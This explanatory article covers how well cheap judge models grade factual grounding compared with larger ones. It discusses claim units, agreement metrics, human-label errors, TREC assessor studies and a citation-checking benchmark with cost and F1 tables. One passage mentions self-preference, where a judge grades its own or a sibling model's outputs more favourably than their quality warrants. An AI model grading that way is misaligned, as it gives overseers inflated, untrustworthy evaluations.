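# How reliable small, cheap judge models are, compared with larger ones, for grading factual grounding

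## What a grounding judge does, and what makes one small

A grounding judge is a language model that reads a source and a claim and decides whether the source supports the claim. Developers need such judges because language models write a lot of text that should be based on documents, such as summaries, answers drawn from a company's files, and research reports with citations. The models that write this text, called generators, sometimes add information that the documents don't contain, an error called hallucination. A person needs a few minutes to check one answer, so checking a million by hand is impractical. Developers instead have a second model do the checking and use its verdicts in leaderboards or as a reward in training.

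Every verdict costs money, and one developer's most expensive model can cost eighty times as much as its cheapest. The cheap models (Anthropic's Claude Haiku, OpenAI's GPT Luna, Google's Gemini Flash Lite) are the obvious candidates for making short yes-or-no decisions in bulk. Whether to trust their verdicts depends first on what they are judging.

### Grounding and truth

A text is grounded if a given source supports everything the text asserts, whether or not those assertions are true. For example, if a web page gives only the height of the Eiffel Tower, 330 metres, a grounding judge should fail the claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", because the page does not support it, even though it is true. If a misprint on the page gave the height as 230 metres, the judge should pass a false claim that repeats the misprint.

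Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, make the same distinction. In their benchmark, a model must answer from a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and may not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. DataRobot, which makes software for building AI agents, also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if it is absent from the source, just as it would an invented one. The rule is for systems that first search for relevant passages and then have a model answer from them. If the model answers from memory instead, it may be right on one question and wrong on the next, and the reader can't check its answers against the passages to tell which.

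Grounding and correctness also differ in practice. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policy from retrieved passages. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.632 for groundedness but only 1.240 for correctness. Such a gap can arise when the search step retrieves the wrong passage and the model reports it faithfully. A GPT-5.4 judge using the same rubric gave an average within 0.035 of the human average for groundedness but 0.202 above it for correctness. Groundedness may be easier to grade because the judge is given all the text it needs.

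A grounded answer can also be useless. A model asked why revenue fell in the third quarter can reply that the company faced challenges, and no document will contradict it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore check separately whether the answer addresses the request, and they count evasive answers as inaccurate. A generator's high grounding score means little without such a check, because the easiest way to get one is to be vague.

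### One judgment, step by step

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted errors in a long report with citations. One error was the claim that a Taylor series, a calculus tool for approximating a function near a point, is a finite sum of terms. The report cites an online calculus textbook for this claim.

A program first extracts the claim and its link. An ordinary web request then confirms that the link opens, which takes no language model. Next, the judge checks whether the source is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the claim. The textbook page covers Taylor series, so the citation passes on relevance. It fails on support because the page defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, while the claim describes a finite one. The judge returns a 1 for relevance and a 0 for support, with a short note on the mismatch.

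The verdict depends on one word. A judge that matched topic and vocabulary would pass the claim, because the page is full of the right terms. The two questions are also easy to confuse. When Leung and colleagues had several models label the citations, the models disagreed about relevance most often where the source had the right topic but the wrong facts.

One weakness of this example is that the claim is false as well as unsupported by the page, so a model that remembers its calculus could reject it without reading the page. The 1889 claim is a better test in this respect, because a judge relying on memory would tend to accept it, and only the source gives a reason to reject it. A test set for a judge should include both kinds of claim.

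### The unit of judgment

A grounding judge can give one verdict for the whole answer or a separate verdict for each sentence, each claim, or each claim paired with its citation. This choice changes the scores a good deal.

Jacovi and colleagues grade whole answers, counting an answer as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. They are this strict because a reader who relies on a long summary cannot tell which of its sentences the model made up. But an answer with one unsupported claim in thirty gets the same zero as one that is entirely invented, and the verdict doesn't show which claims are unsupported.

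A generator's grounding score can depend heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. Suppose each claim has a probability *p* of being grounded, independently of the others, and an answer contains *n* claims. The whole answer is then grounded with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95 and *n* is 20, the same generator scores 95% per claim but about 36% per answer, so the two figures are not comparable.

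The judge's own mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it grades claims one at a time, fails any answer that contains a rejected claim, and wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, then it will wrongly fail a flawless answer of 20 claims with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, assuming its errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers that probability, but a false rejection rate that seems low for single claims can still make grades for whole answers unreliable.

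A program can easily split text into sentences, but one sentence can contain two claims. A page that gives only the tower's height supports half of "The tower is 330 metres tall and opened in 1889", and one verdict for the whole sentence can't show that only the height is supported. Splitting the text into single claims solves this but adds a step, usually another model call, that can introduce errors. For example, "It opened in 1889" can't be checked until the splitting step replaces "it" with the tower's name. If that step inserts the wrong name, the judge will fail a claim that the generator never made.

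The narrowest unit is a claim paired with its citation, as in the Taylor series case. The judge checks whether the cited source supports the claim, so the claim fails if only another document in the bibliography supports it. This suits research reports, whose readers click on the link they see. It also leaves the judge with comparatively little to do, because it checks one claim against one page and doesn't have to search a long answer for the unsupported sentence. Good results on this unit may not carry over to whole answers.

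### Human labels and stronger judges

Testing a judge requires verdicts that are treated as correct, known as gold labels. These can come from people. Jacovi and colleagues, for example, compared their judges with human judgments on 402 held-out responses. Comparing the judge with another model, often a larger one, is quicker and costs far less. Papers report both kinds of comparison as "agreement", sometimes in the same words, but agreement with another model doesn't show how often the judge matches human verdicts.

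*IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about clinical nutrition in Indonesian, used two cheap judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to score the same answers for factuality, completeness and safety. Over 2,879 pairs of scores, their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.652, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is decent evidence that the benchmark's results do not depend on which of the two judges it uses, but it does not show that a nutritionist would agree with either of them. Two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, which kappa would count as agreement.

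Larger judges are also unreliable on hard cases. Leung and colleagues collected verdicts from six models, most of them large, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a human reviewer decided every case on which the six were not unanimous. On the disputed questions of factual support, the individual models matched the reviewer between 43% and 67% of the time. These figures understate the models' overall accuracy because they leave out the cases on which all six agreed. But small and large judges also tend to disagree on hard cases, and a user who assumes the large judge is right about those will often be wrong. The reviewer worked from the models' verdicts, so the gold labels are not wholly independent of those verdicts.

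*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses Haiku 4.5 as its only judge for three measurement tasks, and checks it against human annotators on all three and against a model from another family on one. None of the tasks is grounding, but the approach is worth copying. The human labels show whether the judge is accurate, and the second model can reveal a quirk specific to one model family that a modest human sample would miss.

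### Small by price and small by size

For open models, whose weights anyone can download, "small" refers to the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. About 14 billion is a reasonable upper limit, since a single high-end graphics card can run a model of that size. Developers of closed models usually keep the parameter count secret. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists prices and suggested uses but no parameter count. A closed model therefore counts as small if it comes from its developer's cheapest tier, and large if it comes from the most capable and expensive tiers.

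Larger models usually cost more, but there are exceptions. Leung and colleagues compared eight judges at June 2026 prices, and the cheapest per decision was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with roughly 120 billion parameters. Haiku 4.5 cost about nine times as much, which was around two thirds of the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model.

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026. It costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 and exactly the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). The list prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI (as of late September 2026), Google Cloud and, for Flash-Lite, Morph's (2026) *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)*.

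| Model | Tier | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | small | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | small | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | small | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | small | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | small | $1 | $5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | middle | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | middle | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | large | $4 | $20 |
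| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December 2026 | large | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | large | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | large | $10 | $50 |

A judgment with 3,000 tokens of input (source, claim and instructions) and a 200-token verdict costs 0.04 cents on Haiku 5.5, 0.4 cents on Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 cents on Fable 5.2. The cost of a full grading run also depends on discounts and on how many verdicts go to a larger judge.

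List prices make Haiku 5.5 look somewhat cheaper than it is. Willison found that the same long prompt used about 1.25 times as many tokens as on Haiku 4.5, so the real saving on input is closer to eightfold than tenfold. Users also cannot switch off the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers, and they pay for that text at the output rate. The amount of reasoning varies enormously with the effort setting. When Willison had the model draw a pelican on a bicycle, the drawing cost 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum effort. A yes-or-no verdict should need far less reasoning than a drawing, but the 200 tokens in the example above are optimistic unless the user keeps the effort low.

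Long sources can also raise the price per token. On Haiku 5.5, once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, all of it costs five times as much. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper is about 125,000 tokens, so reading one in a single call would cost about 6.3 cents in input. The same number of tokens would cost 1.25 cents on Luna, whose higher rate starts at 272,000 tokens. A user can avoid the higher rate by giving the judge only the relevant passages, provided the right ones are included.

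A model's place in its developer's range is a steadier guide to what "small" means than its price, because these prices will not last. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GPT-6 Luna came out two months later at half that input price. Top-tier prices fall more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a price one-fifth lower than the previous version's.

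Published research on judges lags behind model releases. Most published tests of Haiku as a judge, including one by Leung and colleagues from July 2026, used Haiku 4.5 or older. *IndoNutriQA* and *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, which came out in October and November, also used Haiku 4.5. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of Haiku 5.5 as a grounding judge. The closest is kikuziro's article on the Japanese developer site Qiita, *Claude Haiku 5.5 は判断特化モデルの代わりになるのか？*, which compares the model with specialised ones for classification, routing and yes-or-no decisions.

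Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as a significant step up from Haiku 4.5 in coding, tool use, computer use and agent work, so it would be a little surprising if it had become a worse grader. But it could easily have become stricter or more lenient, and a pass threshold tuned on Haiku 4.5 may be wrong for it. Until someone tests it, published error rates for Haiku are a starting guess about the current model, and a user who wants to rely on it has to measure its error rate on labelled examples.

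Any judge can grade inaccurately. It can also show self-preference, a tendency to grade its own outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. This bias can extend to other models from the same developer, so it is a concern when Haiku grades answers from a larger Claude model.

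## Measuring agreement with human graders

A user can measure a judge model's error rates by running the model on claims that people have already labelled. Labelling accounts for nearly all the cost. If two people each label the same 500 claims at three minutes a claim, they spend 50 hours in total, while Haiku 5.5 can judge those claims for about 20 cents.

### Building the test set

The claims should come from the generators that the judge will grade, because agreement can change with the generator even when the judge and the human raters stay the same. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored answers from the compressed version of a small model, which ran in the students' app, and from a full-precision version of the same model. On correctness, the judge matched the human consensus on 18 of 43 answers from the compressed version and 30 of 43 from the full-precision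 version. On groundedness, it matched on 28 of 39 and 29 of 39. Grounding judges may therefore be less sensitive to the choice of generator, but a user can only find out by testing.

A random sample from a good generator contains few unsupported claims. Researchers can get more by planting errors, as Leung and colleagues did, or by selecting claims that another model has rejected. Both methods change what the test measures, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a judge will probably catch errors that another model has already caught. Reporting results on such claims separately is safer.

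Two people should then label every claim without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which tests a model judge against two experts, follows this procedure and gives the experts the exact prompt the model receives, so that they all answer the same question. It counts an error only if both experts flagged it. That rule discards any real error that only one of them noticed, so it is better to have someone reopen the source and settle each disagreement. The reported agreement figure should come from before this step. When expert raters of one set of summaries saw each other's scores and rated again, their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, rose from 0.41 to 0.71.

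Finally, the user sets aside part of the labelled data, chooses the prompt and pass threshold using the rest, and scores the judge once on the part set aside. Without this step, the error rates will look too low, since a prompt tuned on one set of claims can do worse on new ones. All claims from the same answer should go in the same part.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose the held-back part has 500 claims, of which 400 are supported. Judge A passes 380 supported claims and 40 unsupported ones. Judge B passes 350 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. In the formulas below, the judge passes *a* supported claims and fails *b*. It passes *c* unsupported claims and fails *d*. *N* is the total number of claims.

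| Metric | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 88% | 88% |
| False acceptance rate | *c* / (*c* + *d*) | 40% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 5% | 12.5% |
| Pass-rate drift | (*a* + *c*) / *N* − (*a* + *b*) / *N* | +4 points | −8 points |
| Pass-class precision | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| Pass-class recall | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 95% | 87.5% |
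| Pass-class F1 | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − (false acceptance + false rejection) / 2 | 77.5% | 88.8% |

In the formula for kappa, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, which here equals accuracy, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance given the two pass rates. Judge A passes 84% of the claims, and 80% pass under the gold labels, so *p*ₑ is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20, or 0.704, and kappa is 0.176 / 0.296, or about 0.59.

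The two judges each make 60 mistakes, so they have the same accuracy, and A has a slightly higher F1. But A accepts four times as many unsupported claims as the other judge. A judge that accepted every claim would still get 80% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89 on this set.

Which judge is better depends on how it is used. If it screens answers before readers see them, B is much safer. If a person reviews every rejected claim, B creates more work because it rejects 140 claims, 50 of them wrongly, while A rejects 80, 20 of them wrongly.

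For comparing generators, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the metric in their title. Their argument starts from the pass rate that a judge reports. If a share *x* of a generator's claims is supported, that pass rate is

(1 − false rejection) × *x* + false acceptance × (1 − *x*).

The reported gap between two generators is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − false acceptance − false rejection. This factor is 0.55 for judge A and 0.775 for judge B, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 5.5 points with A and 7.75 with B. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as this factor. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy

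 picked the judge that ranked models best in 75% of the simulations, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew the error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many simulated judges were worse than guessing, and the advantage among realistic candidates could be quite different. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both generators, which is false for a judge with self-preference.

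Drift and kappa depend on the mix of claims as well as on the judge. If 95% of the claims were supported, judge A's drift would go from +4 points to about −3 with no change in its error rates, because there would be few unsupported claims to accept wrongly and many supported ones to reject wrongly. Its kappa would fall from 0.59 to 0.44. Kappa on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to kappa on another, and zero drift means only that the two kinds of error cancel out. The false acceptance and false rejection rates should change less between benchmarks, provided that the claims are about equally hard. These rates are the figures to report, along with the counts behind them, and they can also be used to correct a generator's measured score.

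### How many labels are enough

The false acceptance rate is less precise than a 500-claim test might suggest, because it is measured on only the 100 unsupported claims. For a measured rate *r* on *n* claims, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*). With *r* = 0.4 and *n* = 100, the margin is 9.6 points, so judge A's real rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Its false rejection rate of 5%, measured on the 400 supported claims, has a margin of about 2 points.

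That is enough to tell A from B, but not to show that a new prompt has cut false acceptance from 40% to 35%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 unsupported claims, which at this mix means labelling about 1,850 claims in all. If the 500 claims are split evenly between tuning and testing, the test set has 50 unsupported claims and a margin of 14 points.

The formula is unreliable when the rate is near zero. A judge that accepts none of 100 unsupported claims could still have a true acceptance rate of about 3% for such claims. The formula also treats claims as independent, but claims from the same answer share a source and often a mistake. Drawing whole answers at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time gives a more accurate interval.

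### Matching averages

Some evaluations compare only the judge's average score with the human average. This is a weak test, because a judge can score some answers too high and others too low and still match the human average.

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the GPT-5.4 judge's average groundedness score was within 0.035 of the human average, but its scores differed from the human consensus on 11 of 39 answers. Weighted kappa, which counts a miss by one step as half as bad as a miss by two, was only 0.40. This means that the average distance between the judge's scores and the human scores was 60% of what chance would produce.

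All three raters gave the same groundedness score to about 90% of the answers, and their kappa with one another averaged 0.87, so a vague question can't explain all of the judge's disagreements with them. The judge's exact-match rate was 72%, but the sample is small and the margin of error is about 14 points. The judge could probably be used to estimate the assistant's average score, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which answers to withhold.

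### What happened when TREC checked its assessors

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the human labels are correct. The largest test of that assumption for grounding comes from TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems answered from passages found by a search step and had to cite a passage for what they wrote.

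*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 system submissions. Both judged whether the first passage cited by a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. On 22 topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On another 14 topics, they labelled 4,165 pairs after seeing GPT-4o's label for each.

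The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they saw GPT-4o's label first. Kappas calculated from the published tables are about 0.33 and 0.57. The two conditions covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase. The label may have helped assessors notice text they would have missed, or led them to defer to the model. Either way, labels assigned after seeing a model's suggestion can't serve as an independent test of that model.

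In the from-scratch condition, GPT-4o gave more credit than the assessor on 31% of the pairs and less on 13%. If only full support counts as a pass, its false acceptance rate was about 27% and its false rejection rate about 25%. If the assessors were right, these error rates are high for what was then a leading model.

Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the original human assessor disagreed, without seeing either label. This person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. On topics the assessor had labeled from scratch, they chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time, the assessor's 31% of the time, and a third label in the remaining cases. On the other topics, they agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time.

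The relabelling covered only disagreements and relied on one person, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o is the better grader. If the relabelled sample is typical, that person is always right, and every label on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed is also right, then GPT-4o was right on about 78% of the from-scratch pairs and the assessors on about 70%. These estimates are generous, since two graders can agree on a wrong label. I would be wary of treating either set of labels as ground truth.

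Human assessors and GPT-4o also made different kinds of mistakes. Assessors missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew, and marked "full support" for claims that aren't in the passage. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. It also marked "partial support" for sentences that shared only a theme with the passage.

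Even so, the two sets of labels ranked the competing systems almost identically. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports a Kendall's tau of 0.88 between the two rankings on the from-scratch topics, which means that about 94% of system pairs came out in the same order. For single answers, tau was 0.47. Errors on individual sentences largely average out over thousands of labels, so a judge that ranks systems well can still be too unreliable to grade a single answer. The 2025 track used longer, multi-part questions, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again includes a comparison with human labels.

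### Errors inside texts that people marked faithful

TREC's assessors labelled one sentence at a time. Many benchmarks instead have one label for a whole summary, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators break this rule by accepting a summary when most of it is right.

Five open models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and each model's verdicts on a summary were combined in two ways. The minimum fails a summary if any sentence fails, while the mean gives partial credit. If annotators also fail a summary for a single ungrounded sentence, and the judges are accurate enough, the benchmark's labels should correlate better with the minimum. On two benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five judges, and on the other two they did so for three of the five.

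Zhang and colleagues checked the judges by labelling the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves, without seeing the models' verdicts. Each judge got the following share of sentences wrong.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 21% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 18% | 23% | 21% |
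| OLMo-3-7B | 16% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 29% | 28% | 20% |
| Usable sentences | 82 | 28 | 226 | 90 |

The largest model did best overall. Qwen3-8B was close to it on three of the four benchmarks, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, did much worse, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of performance. The highest error rate, 29% for Llama, comes from only 28 sentences and has an interval from 11% to 45%. Llama's 28% error rate on DiverSumm is more precise, with an interval from 22% to 35%. These rates combine false acceptances and false rejections, so they don't show which error a judge makes more often.

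A second check provides the most direct evidence against the human labels. The researchers looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. In the summaries they reviewed, the researchers found that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five judges were unsupported. They labelled only flagged sentences, so they in effect knew the judges' verdicts, which may have raised that share.

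The claim that annotators average is less certain. Some of the clearest evidence for it comes from HaluEval, which has no annotators' labels for this purpose. HaluEval treats the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones. In AggreFact-Other, by the researchers' own labels, only 4% of the summaries mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and the two rules can give different results only on mixed summaries. But for someone testing a judge, the effect of the bad labels matters more than the reason for them.

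Measuring agreement with human labels penalises judges that catch errors the annotators missed. In the 500-claim example, suppose the annotators had labelled 20 of the 100 unsupported claims as supported. A perfect judge would reject those 20 claims and score 96%, while a judge that made only the same 20 mistakes would score 100%.

Labelling smaller units helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues took sentences that people had marked faithful, split them into single claims, and still found errors. For example, one sentence named Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386.

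### Agreement among the labellers

High agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are sound. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a counterexample from SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers each rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. One of these is consistency with the source article, which is close to grounding.

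Consistency scores from the open model Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. But the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model did. Although both groups had received the same instructions, the crowdworkers were measuring something different from the experts.

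An agreement figure means little unless the report says who labelled the claims. Testing a panel of graders on a few dozen claims with known answers, including true claims that the source doesn't support, is worthwhile before trusting its labels.

A larger judge doesn't fix this kind of mismatch. Agreement with the crowdworkers on consistency stayed near zero across six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.06 to 0.64 at 7 billion parameters and then levelled off. One expert's scores correlated at 0.93 with those of the other two, far higher than any model's, but the experts had seen each other's first scores before settling on their final ones.

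### Agreement with a stronger judge

Using a large model's verdicts as gold labels would miss any errors that the model shares with the judge being tested. It would, however, avoid the expense of human labels, which are also often wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 could label the 500 claims for about $16.

Suppose a large judge wrongly passes 20 of 100 unsupported claims, and a small judge passes the same 20 and 5 more. The small judge's false acceptance rate is 25%. But if the large judge's verdicts are used as the reference, only 80 of the claims count as unsupported, and the small judge passes 5 of those, so its rate appears to be about 6%. The gap between the two rates depends on how many errors the judges share. If their errors were independent, the small judge would pass about 20 of the 80, and the comparison would give roughly the right rate.

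Judge models make many of the same errors, according to the studies that have measured this overlap. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, yet about two thirds of the judges' errors were shared. Each judge rejected more than a quarter of the answers that were valid but different from the expected one.

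Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether larger models make the same errors as a cheap one. They took 84 of the most confident mistakes made by Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Three inexpensive language models grading the same items repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Higher-priced models from the same three developers repeated it 95% of the time. The tasks involved grading essays, dialogues and other material against rubrics, so the figures may differ for factual grounding. Human raters also disagreed with one another on most of the 84 items, so some of the "mistakes" may be good answers, though this is less likely to explain the repeated errors on items where all the raters agreed.

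The TREC relabelling provides similar evidence for grounding. Llama-3.1 405B also graded the disputed pairs, and on the from-scratch topics its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 between GPT-4o and the person who relabelled the pairs. Both models called about half of the disputed pairs partial support, while that person called half of them full support. Testing GPT-4o against Llama instead of the person would have made GPT-4o look about twice as reliable.

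Judges can also agree because they are all measuring the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a test in which AI agents work together and some receive false facts. The original judge had penalised agents for reporting a teammate's false statement. Three new judges largely agreed with it when their labels counted any mention of the false fact (kappas of 0.65 to 0.72), but much less when the labels counted only what an agent itself asserted (0.36 to 0.41). The new judges agreed well with one another on both labels, so their agreement could not show which label was the right one.

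A stronger judge is still useful for finding human labels worth rechecking, as the check on faithful summaries shows, but a person has to make the decision. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim that people had accepted, they could confirm the error in only 9. The review should also include a random sample of claims on which the judge and the human label agree. If people recheck only the disagreements, every label they change to match the judge's verdict raises the judge's score, while errors the judge shares with the first annotator stay in the gold labels.

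## Small and large general models compared on citation checking

The most direct comparison of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as grounding judges comes from Leung and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC. In July 2026 they published a test of eight general-purpose models on the same citations, and concluded that a citation judge need not be the most expensive model. That conclusion holds for some uses. Haiku 4.5 scored nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on factual support by the usual summary metrics. But Haiku accepted more unsupported claims (53, against 15 for Opus) and wrongly rejected fewer supported ones (23, against 37).

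### Building the citation benchmark

The test material is one long report covering 25 topics, including black holes, sourdough baking, cryptocurrency regulation and the history of the postal system. Leung and colleagues took overviews with cited sources and introduced 19 kinds of error into about 60% of the claims. Some errors are obvious, such as a wrong date or a reversed claim. Others require closer reading, such as a mix of true and false details, credit given to the wrong person, or a specific finding generalized too far. Sometimes the link leads to a real page on the wrong topic.

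A program from the pipeline that Onweller, Lumer and colleagues introduced in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) then extracted 624 pairs, each made up of a claim and a cited page. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program assigns it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own. Each pair gets one verdict on relevance and one on support, for a total of 1,248 decisions.

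The gold labels started with the six labelling models described earlier: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. All six agreed on 870 decisions, which a human reviewer confirmed. The reviewer then settled the other 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 concerned support. A single model dissented in 44% of these disputes, and 12% were even splits.

Under the final labels, 495 of the 624 pages are relevant (79.3%), but only 115 of the claims are supported (18.4%). That second figure is surprisingly low. If about 40% of the claims were unedited, that is roughly 250 pairs, so more than half of the unedited claims must have failed too. (In one passage Leung and colleagues describe most of the claims as clean, which would make the shortfall even larger.)

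Generated citations often fail to support their claims even when no one has altered them. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports. Citations from the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, supported the claim 77% of the time, and twelve of the models scored below 60%. The program's rule for links at the end of a passage probably adds to the problem, since it can pair a page with sentences that the page was never meant to support. These failures make the benchmark more useful because they probably include many true claims that the cited page doesn't support.

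### Scores for all eight judges

All eight judges received the same prompts and answered the two questions in separate calls. The cost column below shows each judge's cost as a multiple of the cheapest judge's, converted from the study's logarithmic index. For example, Opus's index of 1.69 becomes 10^1.69, or about 49. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Relative cost | Support F1 | Support kappa | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa |
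|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 | 0.851 (0.83–0.88) | 0.523 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 | 0.823 (0.79–0.85) | 0.461 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 | 0.908 (0.89–0.93) | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 | 0.888 (0.87–0.91) | 0.542 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 | 0.746 (0.71–0.78) | 0.343 |
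| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 | 0.819 (0.79–0.85) | 0.463 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 | 0.700 (0.66–0.74) | 0.322 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 | 0.866 (0.84–0.89) | 0.551 |

Price predicts quality poorly here. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has a higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both questions, at about an eighth of the cost. Sonnet has the lowest relevance score of all the models, although only Opus costs more. Among the Claude models, support scores rise slowly with price. Opus costs about five times as much as Haiku, and its F1 on support is 0.042 higher.

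Those price ratios date from June 2026. At Anthropic's current list prices, Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much as Haiku 5.5. If the new Haiku grades at least as well as the old one, the financial case for a small Claude judge is much stronger than when Leung and colleagues ran their test.

### Lenient and strict judges

F1 and kappa don't show the direction of a judge's errors, but together with the gold pass rate they determine the underlying counts. Suppose a judge passes *J* of the 624 claims, and *a* of those are supported. Then F1 is 2*a* / (115 + *J*), and kappa gives a second equation in *a* and *J*. Haiku's scores on support fit *a* = 92 and *J* = 145, so it passed 92 supported claims and 53 unsupported ones. The same calculation for the other judges gives the rates below. They match the rates Leung and colleagues state outright,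 such as false rejection rates on support of 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B.

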